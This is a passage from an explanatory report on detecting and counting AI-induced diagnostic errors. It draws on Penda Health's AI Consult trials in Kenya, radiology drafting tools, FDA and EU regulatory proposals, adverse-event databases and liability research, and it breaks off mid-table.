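Suppose the screen processes 10,000 signed reports and performs as it did in the study, flagging 880 of them, of which 140 prove wrong. Experts also check a random 500 of the 9,120 unflagged reports against the images and find five wrong, or 1 percent (an invented result). That implies about 91 more wrong reports:

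| Reports | Number | Reviewed | Found wrong | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 880 | 880 | 140 | 140 |
| Not flagged | 9,120 | 500 | 5 | 91 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,380 | 145 | 231 |

The error rate is therefore about 2.3 percent, instead of the 1.4 percent found by counting only errors in flagged reports, and the screen caught about 61 percent of the errors. Because the estimate for the unflagged reports is based on five errors, the true total could plausibly be from about 170 to 350. Reviewing more unflagged reports would narrow that range. The flagged reports add no sampling uncertainty because the experts checked them all.

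AI-induced errors are especially likely to get past a screen of this kind, because it checks only the text for contradictions and never receives the images. For example, it can flag a fracture that is on the left in the findings and on the right in the impression. Wrong locations, including wrong sides, made up half of the 18 errors confirmed across the three collections of reports in the three-pass study, and such errors also occur in ordinary dictation. But if an AI draft omits a lung nodule and the radiologist doesn't notice, the findings and the impression will agree, leaving no contradiction to flag.

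Tests with planted errors don't establish how many errors a screen misses. DeepSeek-R1 found 84.4 percent of the errors that Shen and colleagues planted when its prompt included a few examples. These were errors of wording, such as a missing "no" or left swapped with right, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would catch a fluent report that is wrong about the scan.

The screen could make a harmful drafting system look beneficial. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 dictated reports contain 140 contradictions and 90 missed findings, and that drafting reduces the contradictions to 40 but raises the missed findings to 190. The total stays at 230, but a screen that caught every contradiction and no missed findings would show errors falling by 71 percent. Experts who checked random unflagged reports against the images would see that missed findings had more than doubled.

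## An AI that comments after the clinician has written: Penda Health in Kenya

At Penda Health, which runs primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi, clinicians write first and the AI then comments on what they have written. Radiologists who use AI drafts, by contrast, can read the AI's text before they form their own opinion. Penda's software logs the entry both before the comment and in its final form, so an auditor can look for correct entries that became wrong. Penda's clinicians made fewer errors with the AI than without it, but those error rates come from finished notes, which the AI also helped to improve.

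### How AI Consult works

Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of academic training and a year of supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs inside the electronic record and uses GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe what happens during a visit:

1. The clinician fills in one of five fields (chief complaint, clinical notes, investigations, diagnosis or medications) and moves on to another part of the record.
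2. The software sends the model everything written so far, together with a summary of relevant guidelines and examples of how to grade problems.
3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green appears as a tick. Yellow, for a moderate concern, appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red, for a safety-critical problem, opens a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.
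5. The clinician keeps the entry or changes it. If it changes, the model checks it again.

Penda first tried running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient, and they found it awkward to change.

In one published example, a clinician diagnosed bacterial tonsillitis in a vomiting two-year-old whose blood test also showed anaemia with small red cells. A red alert flagged the anaemia and suggested investigating causes such as iron deficiency. The clinician then added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis. This corrected the omission but overstated the evidence, because the record contains no iron test and inherited disorders such as thalassaemia can also cause small red cells. The tonsillitis diagnosis was also doubtful, because the test for streptococcus was negative, but the alert did not flag it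 and the clinician kept it.

### Finding changes from right to wrong

Penda's system stores the clinician's entry, the AI's response and the final record, so experts who review all three can usually tell an AI-induced error from one shared by the clinician and the AI. When the AI writes a draft first, the clinician's own opinion is never recorded.

A clinician may change an entry after a comment for another reason, such as a test result that arrived in between. Penda also ran AI Consult in shadow mode for clinicians without access to it, grading their entries without showing them the results. Between 45 and 50 percent of their visits began with at least one red grade, but only about 40 percent ended with one. Either these clinicians improved some entries unprompted, or the model graded similar text differently the second time.

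The hidden-AI group therefore provides a baseline for ordinary revision. Suppose experts assess the first and final diagnoses in 1,000 visits from each group (all figures invented):

| Diagnosis | AI hidden | AI visible |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first entry | 350 | 350 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 20 | 60 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 5 | 15 |
| Wrong in the final record | 335 | 305 |

Comparing final records would show only that the AI reduced errors by 30. The logs would show that it led to 40 more corrections and 10 new errors. An auditor could then read the 15 harmful changes one by one and see which followed bad advice.

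Korom and colleagues did not report such a count. They used the logs to track how often visits began and ended with a red grade, and published a few before-and-after examples, all favourable to the tool. Penda's quality team had come closer to doing so with an earlier version, which commented only when the clinician asked. The team compared the record before the AI's response with the final record in 100 random visits, and found no unsafe advice or harmful effect in the 99 it could assess. By the rule of three, this is compatible with harm in up to 3 percent of visits, or up to 12,000 of Penda's 400,000 visits a year.

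### The 2025 study and OpenAI's part in it

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The 57 clinicians with the tool handled 20,589 visits, and the 49 without it handled 18,990. These add up to 39,579, although the abstract gives 39,849. The main results come from the period after 1 March, by which time Penda had made the tool faster and begun coaching clinicians to use it.

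| Type of error | Without AI | With AI | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 28% | 19% | 31.8% (21.9–40.5) |
| Investigations | 35% | 31% | 10.3% (1.0–18.8) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16.0% (6.9–24.2) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 12.7% (6.8–18.3) |

The error rates in the table are approximate, calculated from the published reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error. They are far higher than the rates in radiology partly because the definition of an error was broad. A medicine that might cause minor, unnecessary harm counted as a treatment error.

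The reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for differences between clinicians and clinics, but the reduction in investigation errors was no longer statistically significant. In the first month, before the coaching, diagnostic errors fell by 6.4 percent, with an interval from −5.6 to 17.1.

OpenAI supplied the model, paid for the study, selected the physicians who judged the notes, and helped analyze and report the results. It employs seven of the 18 authors, and Penda employs ten. According to OpenAI, Penda built the tool. UCSF's *Editor's Pick* notes that the paper is a preprint that has not completed peer review. The study team released its analysis code but withheld the data for privacy reasons.

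### What physicians could judge from the notes

A group of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, reviewed the documentation from 5,666 randomly selected visits. They did not know which group a visit came from, or that the study involved an AI tool. They rated the history, investigations, diagnosis and treatment from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. For diagnosis, a 5 meant the main diagnosis was the most likely one and nothing was missing. A 2 meant the findings did not support the main diagnosis well or a critical additional diagnosis was missing.

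Two physicians rated each of 1,387 visits, and one rated each of the rest. Where two physicians rated a visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only modestly better than chance, with a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). For diagnosis, they agreed on about two-thirds of visits, compared with the 57 percent expected by chance. As in the blinded X-ray comparisons, such disagreement tends to make a difference between the groups harder to detect.

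Differences in the notes could bias reviewers' scores. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the median note was about 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. In one example, the AI asked a clinician to record how often a ten-month-old was passing loose stools, and the clinician added that it happened every four to six hours, in small amounts. A reviewer would give that history a higher score and might also consider the treatment better justified, even if the child received the same care.

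The physicians also ticked specific faults, some of which depend more on documentation than others. Missing advice or follow-up plans fell from 62.6 to 55.4 percent of visits, but clinicians may have started writing down advice they were already giving. Inappropriate medicines fell from 59.4 to 52.3 percent. Better notes alone are less likely to explain this drop, because the prescription itself is in the record, though a fuller history can make a prescription look more reasonable.

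Fuller notes can also make the AI group look worse, because a reviewer can fault a clinician for ignoring a symptom only if the note mentions it. The net direction of the bias is therefore uncertain, except for the history score, which measures documentation directly.

Physicians' ratings showed a 12.7 percent reduction in treatment errors, while ratings of the same kind of records by OpenAI's newer model GPT-4.1 showed a 21.5 percent reduction. Clinicians had been revising their notes to satisfy one OpenAI model before another graded the notes. Korom and colleagues suggest that the larger reduction could be an instance of Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable once people work towards it.

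An auditor could avoid the problem by using the before-and-after logs to make two versions of each visit. Both would contain the final, fuller history, but one would show the first diagnosis and prescription and the other the final ones. Blinded physicians would then judge the two decisions on identical evidence, with different physicians seeing each version. The auditor would have to leave out visits in which new test results arrived between the two decisions, because those results would make the first decision look worse in hindsight.

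### Better notes without clearly better health

Health outcomes don't depend on how well a clinician writes notes. In Penda's follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60 percent of patients had no follow-up data.

A later trial at 16 Penda clinics measured health as its main outcome. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, *Nature Medicine*, 2026). Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients with the AI (2.2 percent) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0 percent). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the AI, but the 95 percent interval ran from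 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports this as a 23 percent decrease in treatment failures, although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with the AI. Adjustment can reverse the direction of the difference because the two groups were unevenly spread across clinics. At the Kawangware clinic, for instance, 329 patients were in the AI group and 24 in the other. Bilal Mateen, a co-author of the trial, told WEMU that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

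Reviewers again preferred the AI group's notes. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with the AI (interval 1.28 to 2.36), and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high (1.25 to 2.34). But the trial found no clear difference in how clinicians used antibiotics for fever, treated high blood pressure or diagnosed malnutrition in children. This could mean that the AI improved the notes more than the care, or that the groups were too small to show a difference, since only 315 patients had the relevant fever. Spending on antibiotics fell by 15 US cents per patient, in an analysis the researchers added afterwards.

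### Harmful advice and ignored warnings

During the 2025 study, Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports, seven of them about patients in the AI group. Reviewers found no case in which the AI's advice had created a new risk. In three of the seven, the AI did not suggest a safer course, for example when a clinician prescribed an unsuitable medicine in early pregnancy. In another three, it gave a warning that might have prevented or reduced the harm if the clinician had seen or followed it. One of those three patients was an infant who died, at a time when red alerts did not appear reliably. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after the AI had raised several red alerts that were hidden from the clinician.

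Safety reports, like addenda to radiology reports, cover only the errors that someone notices. The physicians' reviews covered ordinary visits and provide weak evidence of errors that the AI may have caused. They found unjustified tests in 15.8 percent of visits with the AI and 13.9 percent without it, and probably incorrect additional diagnoses in 12.8 percent with it and 12.0 percent without. Neither difference is statistically significant, but a tool that keeps suggesting further tests and diagnoses could plausibly cause both.

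In the later trial, an expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 clearly unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed 195 of the 1,000 alerts fully and 573 partly. If they followed the 42 unsafe or inappropriate alerts as often as the rest, about 32 of those would have influenced a patient's record or care. An auditor looking for cases where a clinician changed a right decision to a wrong one should start with bad alerts that were followed.

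Unjustified responses to alerts were more common than bad alerts. The panel considered the clinician's response unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. Clinicians rejected only 232 alerts outright, so in at least 484 of those cases they had followed the advice at least in part, though many had presumably not gone far enough.

Penda tracks ignored warnings through the share of visits that end with a red grade. In the 2025 study, this share began at 35 to 40 percent in both groups and fell to 20 percent among clinicians who could see the alerts. For the clinician at the tenth percentile, it fell from 20 percent to zero. Managers had told clinicians in this group how they ranked against their colleagues. This encouraged them to read the alerts, but it also penalised anyone who correctly rejected a bad one. At the trial's rate, about four in every 100 red alerts will be unsafe, and a clinician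 can clear those only by accepting the advice or rewording the note until it passes.

A red grade also does not reliably indicate an error. Physicians found a diagnostic error in 46 percent of visits that ended with a red grade for diagnosis. They also found one in 21 percent of visits that ended with a green grade, and the equivalent figure for treatment was 34 percent. A clinician who takes the green tick as approval could stop looking too soon, which would be automation bias by omission. The before-and-after record would not reveal this, because the entry would be unchanged.

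### Whether the first entry is still unaided

Clinicians who expect the AI to check their work may write their first entries carelessly. Those entries would then contain errors the clinicians would not have made without the AI, and the AI would get credit for correcting them.

If this had happened at Penda, the share of visits that began with a red grade should have risen, but it fell from 45 to 35 percent in the AI group during the study and stayed at 45 to 50 percent in the other group. The share for treatment alone fell by about 10 to 15 percentage points. Korom and colleagues conclude that the clinicians were learning from the alerts.

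This is good evidence against widespread carelessness, at least over 11 weeks, but the AI did the grading. Clinicians may have learned to enter what the model checks for, such as a complete set of vital signs, without getting better at diagnosis. They could also have grown careless about things the model doesn't check. Blinded physicians could settle this by rating a random sample of first entries from both groups.

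If the clinicians did learn from the AI, the first entry reflects weeks of its feedback and isn't a true unaided reading. An audit that used it as the baseline would miss both the errors this learning prevents and any bad habits the clinicians picked up from the AI. The hidden-AI group is a better baseline, but the AI may have indirectly influenced that group too. One clinician told the researchers that the improvement in notes had "a ripple effect on non users of AI".

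A more immediate problem is that clinicians may already have seen AI Consult's comments on the history and tests by the time they enter a diagnosis, because it comments at several stages of a visit. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told WEMU about a baby with a fever and a stuffy nose. A yellow alert about the baby's heart rate prompted her to listen to his heart, and she heard a sign of a congenital defect. She believes she would otherwise have missed it and sent him home. But the alert came before she had finished examining him, so the record cannot show what she would have diagnosed alone.

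To get an unaided diagnosis, Penda would have to hold back every AI comment until the clinician had entered a diagnosis. This would delay useful prompts like the one Njeri received, so a hospital might do it only in a random share of visits, as with withheld drafts, and exempt urgent alerts.

First entries can also be incomplete rather than wrong. The software checks a field as soon as the clinician leaves it, even if the clinician plans to finish it later, so an auditor who counted every gap as an error would overstate how many errors the AI prevented. Some of Penda's clinicians used to write their notes after the patient had collected the medicine. In those visits, the patient may have received the wrong drug even if the prescription in the record was corrected, so the auditor should also check what the pharmacy dispensed.

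## Where such errors are reported: regulators, hospitals and courts

Penda's staff reported patient harm internally. An American clinician who realises that an AI system contributed to a wrong diagnosis can also report it to the FDA or a hospital's peer reviewers, and the patient can sue. None of these channels routinely records what the clinician would have concluded alone, so they don't separate AI-induced errors from those the clinician would have made anyway. The FDA is considering new ways to monitor generative AI, but these focus on the software's output rather than on what clinicians do with it.

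### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. It is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no change of policy. The FDA also left open whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. Rick Abramson, who directs the FDA's Digital Health Center of Excellence, has said the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. That could take years. The FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the key guidance came years later, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

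The paper describes two stages of testing before a device reaches the market. In benchmarking, the manufacturer runs the finished product on large sets of test cases, away from patients. In clinical confirmation, it tries the product in more realistic conditions, which could involve old patient records, shadow mode, actors playing patients, expert review of real cases or a prospective study.

The FDA's discussion paper treats automation bias as something to benchmark. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists it under "communication and comprehension", next to health literacy, empathy and coercive language. A benchmark could reveal that a draft sounds more certain than the image justifies, but not how many radiologists would sign it. Shadow mode couldn't show that either, because it hides the output from them. The FDA also suggests that some devices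 might not need a prospective study, so under these ideas a drafting tool could reach the market before anyone had measured how many errors it induces.

The FDA suggests three kinds of monitoring for devices already in use:

1. **Re-benchmarking.** The manufacturer periodically repeats the original tests and checks that the device still meets the same thresholds.
2. **Clinician review.** Independent clinicians periodically examine a sample of real inputs and outputs.
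3. **Drift monitoring.** Someone tracks the device's performance over time to detect a decline.

Many medical products run on a language model that another company can update, perhaps without the manufacturer's knowledge. Re-benchmarking is well suited to this problem, because rerunning the old test cases would show whether the answers had changed. But the old cases won't reveal that a device does badly on images from a hospital's new scanner, so somebody also has to look at current patients.

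The most contentious question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before approval if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, proposed this trade to the agency in 2024. It argues that a premarket study tests one version on one population months before launch, whereas monitoring also catches failures that nobody predicted. The trade would save manufacturers money too. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) points out that earlier FDA guidance already allowed postmarket data to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness, but that the agency has been reluctant to make the trade in practice. She adds that the new monitoring ideas may require new legal powers.

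In the paper, the FDA also wants the expert adjudicators who judge a device's answers during benchmarking to be independent of both the device's sponsor and the developer of the underlying model. Those expectations "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM" (large language model). OpenAI's GPT-4.1 would therefore not qualify to judge the Penda notes, because clinicians had revised them on the advice of GPT-4o, which OpenAI also developed.

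Models from rival companies can make the same mistakes if they were trained on much of the same text. Innolitics recommends checking a language-model judge against a subsample that people have adjudicated, which would catch some of these shared mistakes. The same precautions would make sense for the "machine-based supervisory agents" that the FDA asks about, which could do some of the monitoring after approval.

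### Reviewing outputs without the signed report

A review of the AI's inputs and outputs would not catch errors in how clinicians use the output, unless the reviewers also saw the signed report. Suppose a hospital drafts 10,000 reports a month with AI, and 400 drafts contain an error in January and another 400 in June (all figures invented). In January, radiologists correct 300 of the 400, leaving 100 signed reports with errors. By June they have come to trust the system and correct only 200, leaving 200 with errors.

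| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 400 | 400 |
| Corrected before signing | 300 | 200 |
| Draft errors in signed reports | 100 | 200 |

The number of draft errors reaching patients has doubled, but all three kinds of monitoring would show a stable device, because the device hasn't changed. Output review would also miss errors that occur when a radiologist deletes a correct finding or misreads an ambiguous sentence. Adding the signed report to the sample would solve both problems, but showing which of the 200 errors the AI caused would still require a baseline of unaided readings, for example from cases where the draft is withheld.

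The manufacturer often has the input and the output, while the hospital has the signed report. The FDA asks how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, institutions, professional societies and others, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A sensible division would make the manufacturer responsible for the drafts and the hospital responsible for what its clinicians sign, and would require them to exchange these records. Mosaic is unusual because its parent company runs the radiology practice and so has access to both sets of records.

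The public had until 19 October to comment, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 submissions. One came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device manufacturers and AI developers. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) lists the degree of user reliance and the availability of meaningful human oversight among the factors relevant to postmarket monitoring. This is promising because the FDA's three options leave out reliance. But the Chamber treats reliance as a factor in judging how risky a device is, and measuring it in practice would be a further step. The Chamber also asks the FDA for examples of when shadow-mode results are reliable enough to support a device's review. For the risk of AI-induced errors, those results should never be considered sufficient on their own.

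### Why the FDA refused to exempt radiology AI

In April 2026, the FDA explained why hospitals and manufacturers may not notice a device's errors. Harrison.ai, a radiology software company, had asked the agency to exempt four types of AI device from 510(k) review, in which a company shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The exemption would have let a company with clearance for a relevant device skip review for further ones if it met certain conditions, including having a monitoring plan.

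A petition to deregulate AI devices argued that few adverse events had been linked to them. The FDA rejected it, replying that performance failures that put patients at risk, such as false positives, aren't documented as adverse events (Aguilar, 2026, *FDA rejects proposal to deregulate AI devices*). The agency added that its own reviews may be one reason for the low numbers.

The petition also claimed that radiologists readily detect changes in a device's performance by looking at the images. The FDA disagreed, replying that nobody may know whether the reader, the software and the true state of disease agree until after a misdiagnosis (Carey, *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*). On a screening mammogram, a doctor often can't tell a true positive from a false one without a biopsy. Missed cancers are even harder to discover, because a woman with a clear result doesn't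 normally have a biopsy.

This refusal is compatible with the question the FDA asked in August. Harrison.ai's plan would have removed premarket review for some devices and let manufacturers decide what monitoring was enough, with no way for the FDA to evaluate each manufacturer's monitoring plan. In the August paper, the FDA keeps the review and asks how much uncertainty it can tolerate. But the FDA's reasoning in April applies to both the plan and the paper. If radiologists don't notice a device's errors, monitoring that depends on their complaints can't make up for weaker evidence before approval.

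In its reply, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, Harrison.ai supports replacing reader studies, in which several clinicians read cases with the AI, with tests of the software alone. It says reader studies are costly and often unlike real practice, and that tests of the software can suffice because clinicians routinely verify its recommendations. The experiments with wrong advice give good reason to doubt this, since even very experienced radiologists often followed the advice. Reader studies may well be unrealistic, but dropping them would remove the only premarket evidence that can measure AI-induced errors.

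### What the adverse-event database records

The FDA collects reports of device problems in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused or contributed to, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they recurred. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Clinicians and patients can report voluntarily. The regulations count user error as a way a device can contribute to harm, so a radiologist's acceptance of an AI tool's false negative could be part of a reportable event.

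A typical record contains:

- the device's brand name, manufacturer and product code
- the type of event, such as death, injury or malfunction
- standard codes for the device problem and the patient's problem
- a free-text account of what happened

The device codes include false negative and false positive results. No structured field records whether the clinician saw the output before forming an opinion, what the signed report said, or what an unaided reading would have been. A careful reporter could put all this in the free text, but anyone counting such cases would then have to read the reports one by one.

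In the earlier example, an AI draft described a liver with a small lesion as normal, and the radiologist kept the sentence. If the lesion turned out to be cancer a year later, the hospital would have to discover that the sentence came from the software before it could report an injury with a false negative result. The record would not show whether the radiologist would have found the lesion without the software.

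Lyell, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *More than algorithms*, examined 266 MAUDE reports on devices that use machine learning. They attributed 93 percent of the events to the device and 7 percent, about 19 events, to how people used it. The events involving use were about four times as likely to have harmed someone. Their small number is weak evidence that they are rare, because staff notice at once when software rejects an image but seldom notice when a radiologist has accepted a false negative.

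Despite this weakness, officials have treated low counts as a sign of safety. According to AuntMinnie, the US government proposed in January 2021 exempting broad classes of AI and computer-aided detection software from 510(k) review, partly because MAUDE contained few adverse event reports involving them. The next administration abandoned the plan.

The American Hospital Association has asked the FDA to adapt adverse-event reporting to problems specific to AI, such as algorithmic instability, according to 24x7. These are problems with the software, so the change would not by itself show how clinicians respond to the software. Medical Device Network describes a proposal to build mandatory feedback into the AI tool's interface. This would save clinicians time, and the software could automatically attach its version number, the draft and the signed report. The feedback would still cover only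 errors that someone notices.

### Peer review, peer learning and a national registry

Many American radiology departments have used RADPEER, a peer-review programme of the American College of Radiology. A radiologist reading a new scan looks at the patient's earlier scan and scores the report a colleague wrote on it.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | The reviewer agrees with the report |
| 2 | Discrepancy, but an understandable miss |
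| 3 | Discrepancy on a finding that radiologists should make most of the time |

The reviewer adds "a" to a score of 2 or 3 if the discrepancy is unlikely to be clinically significant and "b" if it is likely to be. The scale covers how difficult the finding was and how much it mattered, but not what caused the error. A radiologist who misses an obvious fracture gets a 3b whether they overlooked it while dictating or signed an AI draft that omitted it.

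A tick box for "AI used" would do little to fix this. If 90 percent of a department's reports began as AI drafts and the drafts had no effect on errors, about 90 percent of the reports with errors would still have the box ticked. The reviewer needs the draft to see whether it contained the error, and the department still needs a baseline error rate for clinicians working without AI.

AI drafting could also weaken RADPEER because the reviewer, who is reading the new scan for clinical purposes, may be using a draft from the same system that drafted the old report. If the software omitted a small lung nodule last year and omits it again today, the reviewer may sign the new draft and give the old report a 1, the score for agreement.

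Some departments have replaced scores with peer learning, in which radiologists submit instructive cases for colleagues to discuss. These departments commonly sort the cases into missed findings, misinterpretations, communication problems and "great calls". A radiologist who doesn't fear a bad score may be more willing to admit that a draft was misleading, and a group might recognise a pattern, such as drafts that keep omitting rib fractures. But radiologists choose which cases to submit, so the cases can't provide an error rate. Their accounts of what they would have seen without the draft are also unreliable, for the reasons Lehner and Yeo give.

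The College's Assess-AI registry operates on a larger scale. Participating sites contribute the AI's results, the radiologists' reports and details of the examination, such as the type of scanner and the patient's age and sex. The registry compares the AI's result with the finding in the report, and each site can compare its figures with those of other sites. If agreement falls at one hospital just after it replaces a scanner, the registry can provide an early warning.

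Its weakness is that it uses the radiologist's report as the reference, so an AI error that the radiologist accepted counts as agreement. Suppose an AI is wrong on 50 of 1,000 scans at each of two hospitals, and radiologists always accept its correct results (invented figures again):

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors rejected | 40 | 10 |
| AI errors accepted | 10 | 40 |
| Agreement between AI and report | 96% | 99% |

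Hospital B accepts four times as many errors but has the better agreement rate. A very high or rising rate should therefore prompt an expert review of some of the agreements.

In comments to the FDA on measuring AI in real-world use, the American College of Radiology stressed the importance of local acceptance testing and continuous monitoring. During acceptance testing, a hospital could record its radiologists' unaided readings before they have seen any of the AI's output.

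### Guidance for hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, issued guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025 together with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. Hospitals can choose whether to follow it. It has seven elements:

1. AI policies and governance
2. patient privacy and transparency
3. data security and protection of data use
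4. ongoing quality monitoring
5. voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety events
6. assessment of risk and bias
7. education and training

"Blinded" here means that the reports don't identify the patients or the hospital. A hospital could send them to a patient safety organisation, which collects confidential reports from many providers. Pooling reports can reveal a national pattern in faults that each hospital sees only once a year and might put down to bad luck. But the guidance doesn't supply standard categories for attributing an error to the AI or the clinician. One hospital might report every error that appeared in a draft and another only those it believed the draft had caused, so their combined total would be of little use.

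### Duties and dates in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. AI-based medical devices are high-risk if an outside body must assess them before sale, which applies to most diagnostic software. Awareness is a modest goal, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still reasoned less accurately after wrong advice. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how often over-reliance leads to a wrong diagnosis.

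High-risk systems must also log events automatically, and hospitals must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That minimum is too short for many diagnostic errors. If a missed cancer comes to light after 18 months, the hospital may already have lawfully deleted the evidence of what the AI displayed.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, including data from the organisations that use it. Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, but for medical devices this covers only breaches of fundamental rights law. Manufacturers report harm to a patient's health under the Medical Device Regulation, which already applies. They must normally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within ten if a patient has died or unexpectedly suffered a serious deterioration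 in health.

The Medical Device Regulation comes closer than the AI Act to covering AI-induced errors. Its definition of an incident includes use errors due to a device's ergonomic features. A drafting screen that lets a radiologist sign without scrolling to the end of the report might count as such a feature. Manufacturers must also report any statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of less serious incidents. This requirement could reveal a gradual rise in accepted AI errors before anyone suffers serious harm, but only if the manufacturer has an expected rate for comparison and hospitals supply the signed reports.

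The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The duties may change again, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to move medical devices to a part of the Act where most of these duties would not apply directly.

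### Records in court

A hospital that stores AI drafts and warnings also creates potential evidence for a lawsuit. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) tested how such evidence might influence a jury in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*. More than 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist accused of missing either a brain bleed or a cancer. The researchers varied only what they said about the AI, and asked participants whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

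| Information about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its clear results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants were more likely to blame the radiologist when the radiologist had rejected a correct AI flag. In the brain-bleed case, this effect disappeared when participants knew how often the AI raised false alarms. In the cancer case, knowing either kind of error rate shifted opinion in the same direction, but the changes were not statistically significant.

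Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate together, so the percentages are a poor forecast of verdicts. The experiment also didn't test AI-induced error, because participants who learned that the AI had missed the abnormality weren't told whether the radiologist would have found it alone. If they had known that the AI caused the miss, they might have judged the radiologist less harshly for being misled, or more harshly for trusting the software.

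The results still give hospitals a reason to measure the AI's error rates locally, because both rates in the table depend on how common the disease is. In the reconstructed figures from Northwell's aneurysm study, 46 of the AI's 211 flags (22 percent) and at least 30 of its 3,645 clear results (0.8 percent) were wrong. The second rate is close to the 1 percent in the experiment, but a lawyer who told a jury that half of that AI's flags were false would be greatly exaggerating. Without records of its AI's errors, a hospital could not properly make or refute an argument based on error rates.

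The experiment also shows why a hospital's lawyers might prefer fewer records. Any rejected flag that turns out to have been right could help a patient's case. Shadow mode creates a particular risk because the archive may contain correct warnings that the hospital deliberately hid from its clinicians. This is another reason to have experts check the archived warnings promptly.

Deleting the records also has legal risks. An American court can penalise a hospital for destroying relevant evidence after the hospital should have expected a lawsuit. Under the EU's new product liability rules, which cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. A radiologist misled by the software would also have trouble proving it without the draft.

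American law partly protects audits. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 generally keeps analyses prepared for a patient safety organisation out of lawsuits, but it does not protect the original medical record. A hospital may be able to keep its experts' opinion on what caused an error confidential but have to hand over the draft, the AI's flag and the signed report. Since a court may see those, radiologists would be wise to note briefly why they rejected a flag, for example "calcification, unchanged since 2023". The note would also help an auditor tell whether the radiologist considered the flag or never read it.

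## Error categories and an audit cycle assembled from the cases

To count AI-induced errors in routine care, an auditor needs the unaided reading, the AI draft and an independent judgement of the signed report, all for the same patient. The best experiments with wrong advice had equivalents of all three, but under artificial conditions. None of the cases from routine care had all three, although Penda came close.

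### What each case could show

| Case | Unaided reading | AI output kept | Final report judged | Reviewers blinded | Errors it could show |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong-advice experiments | In some | Yes | Yes, against known answers | Not needed | Baseline, AI-induced and prevented errors, as rates |
| Planted errors in CT drafts | By other readers | Yes | Yes, by one radiologist | Not described | Total errors with and without drafts |
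| Northwestern | Earlier reports on other patients | Yes | A sample of 800 | Yes | Total errors, by type |
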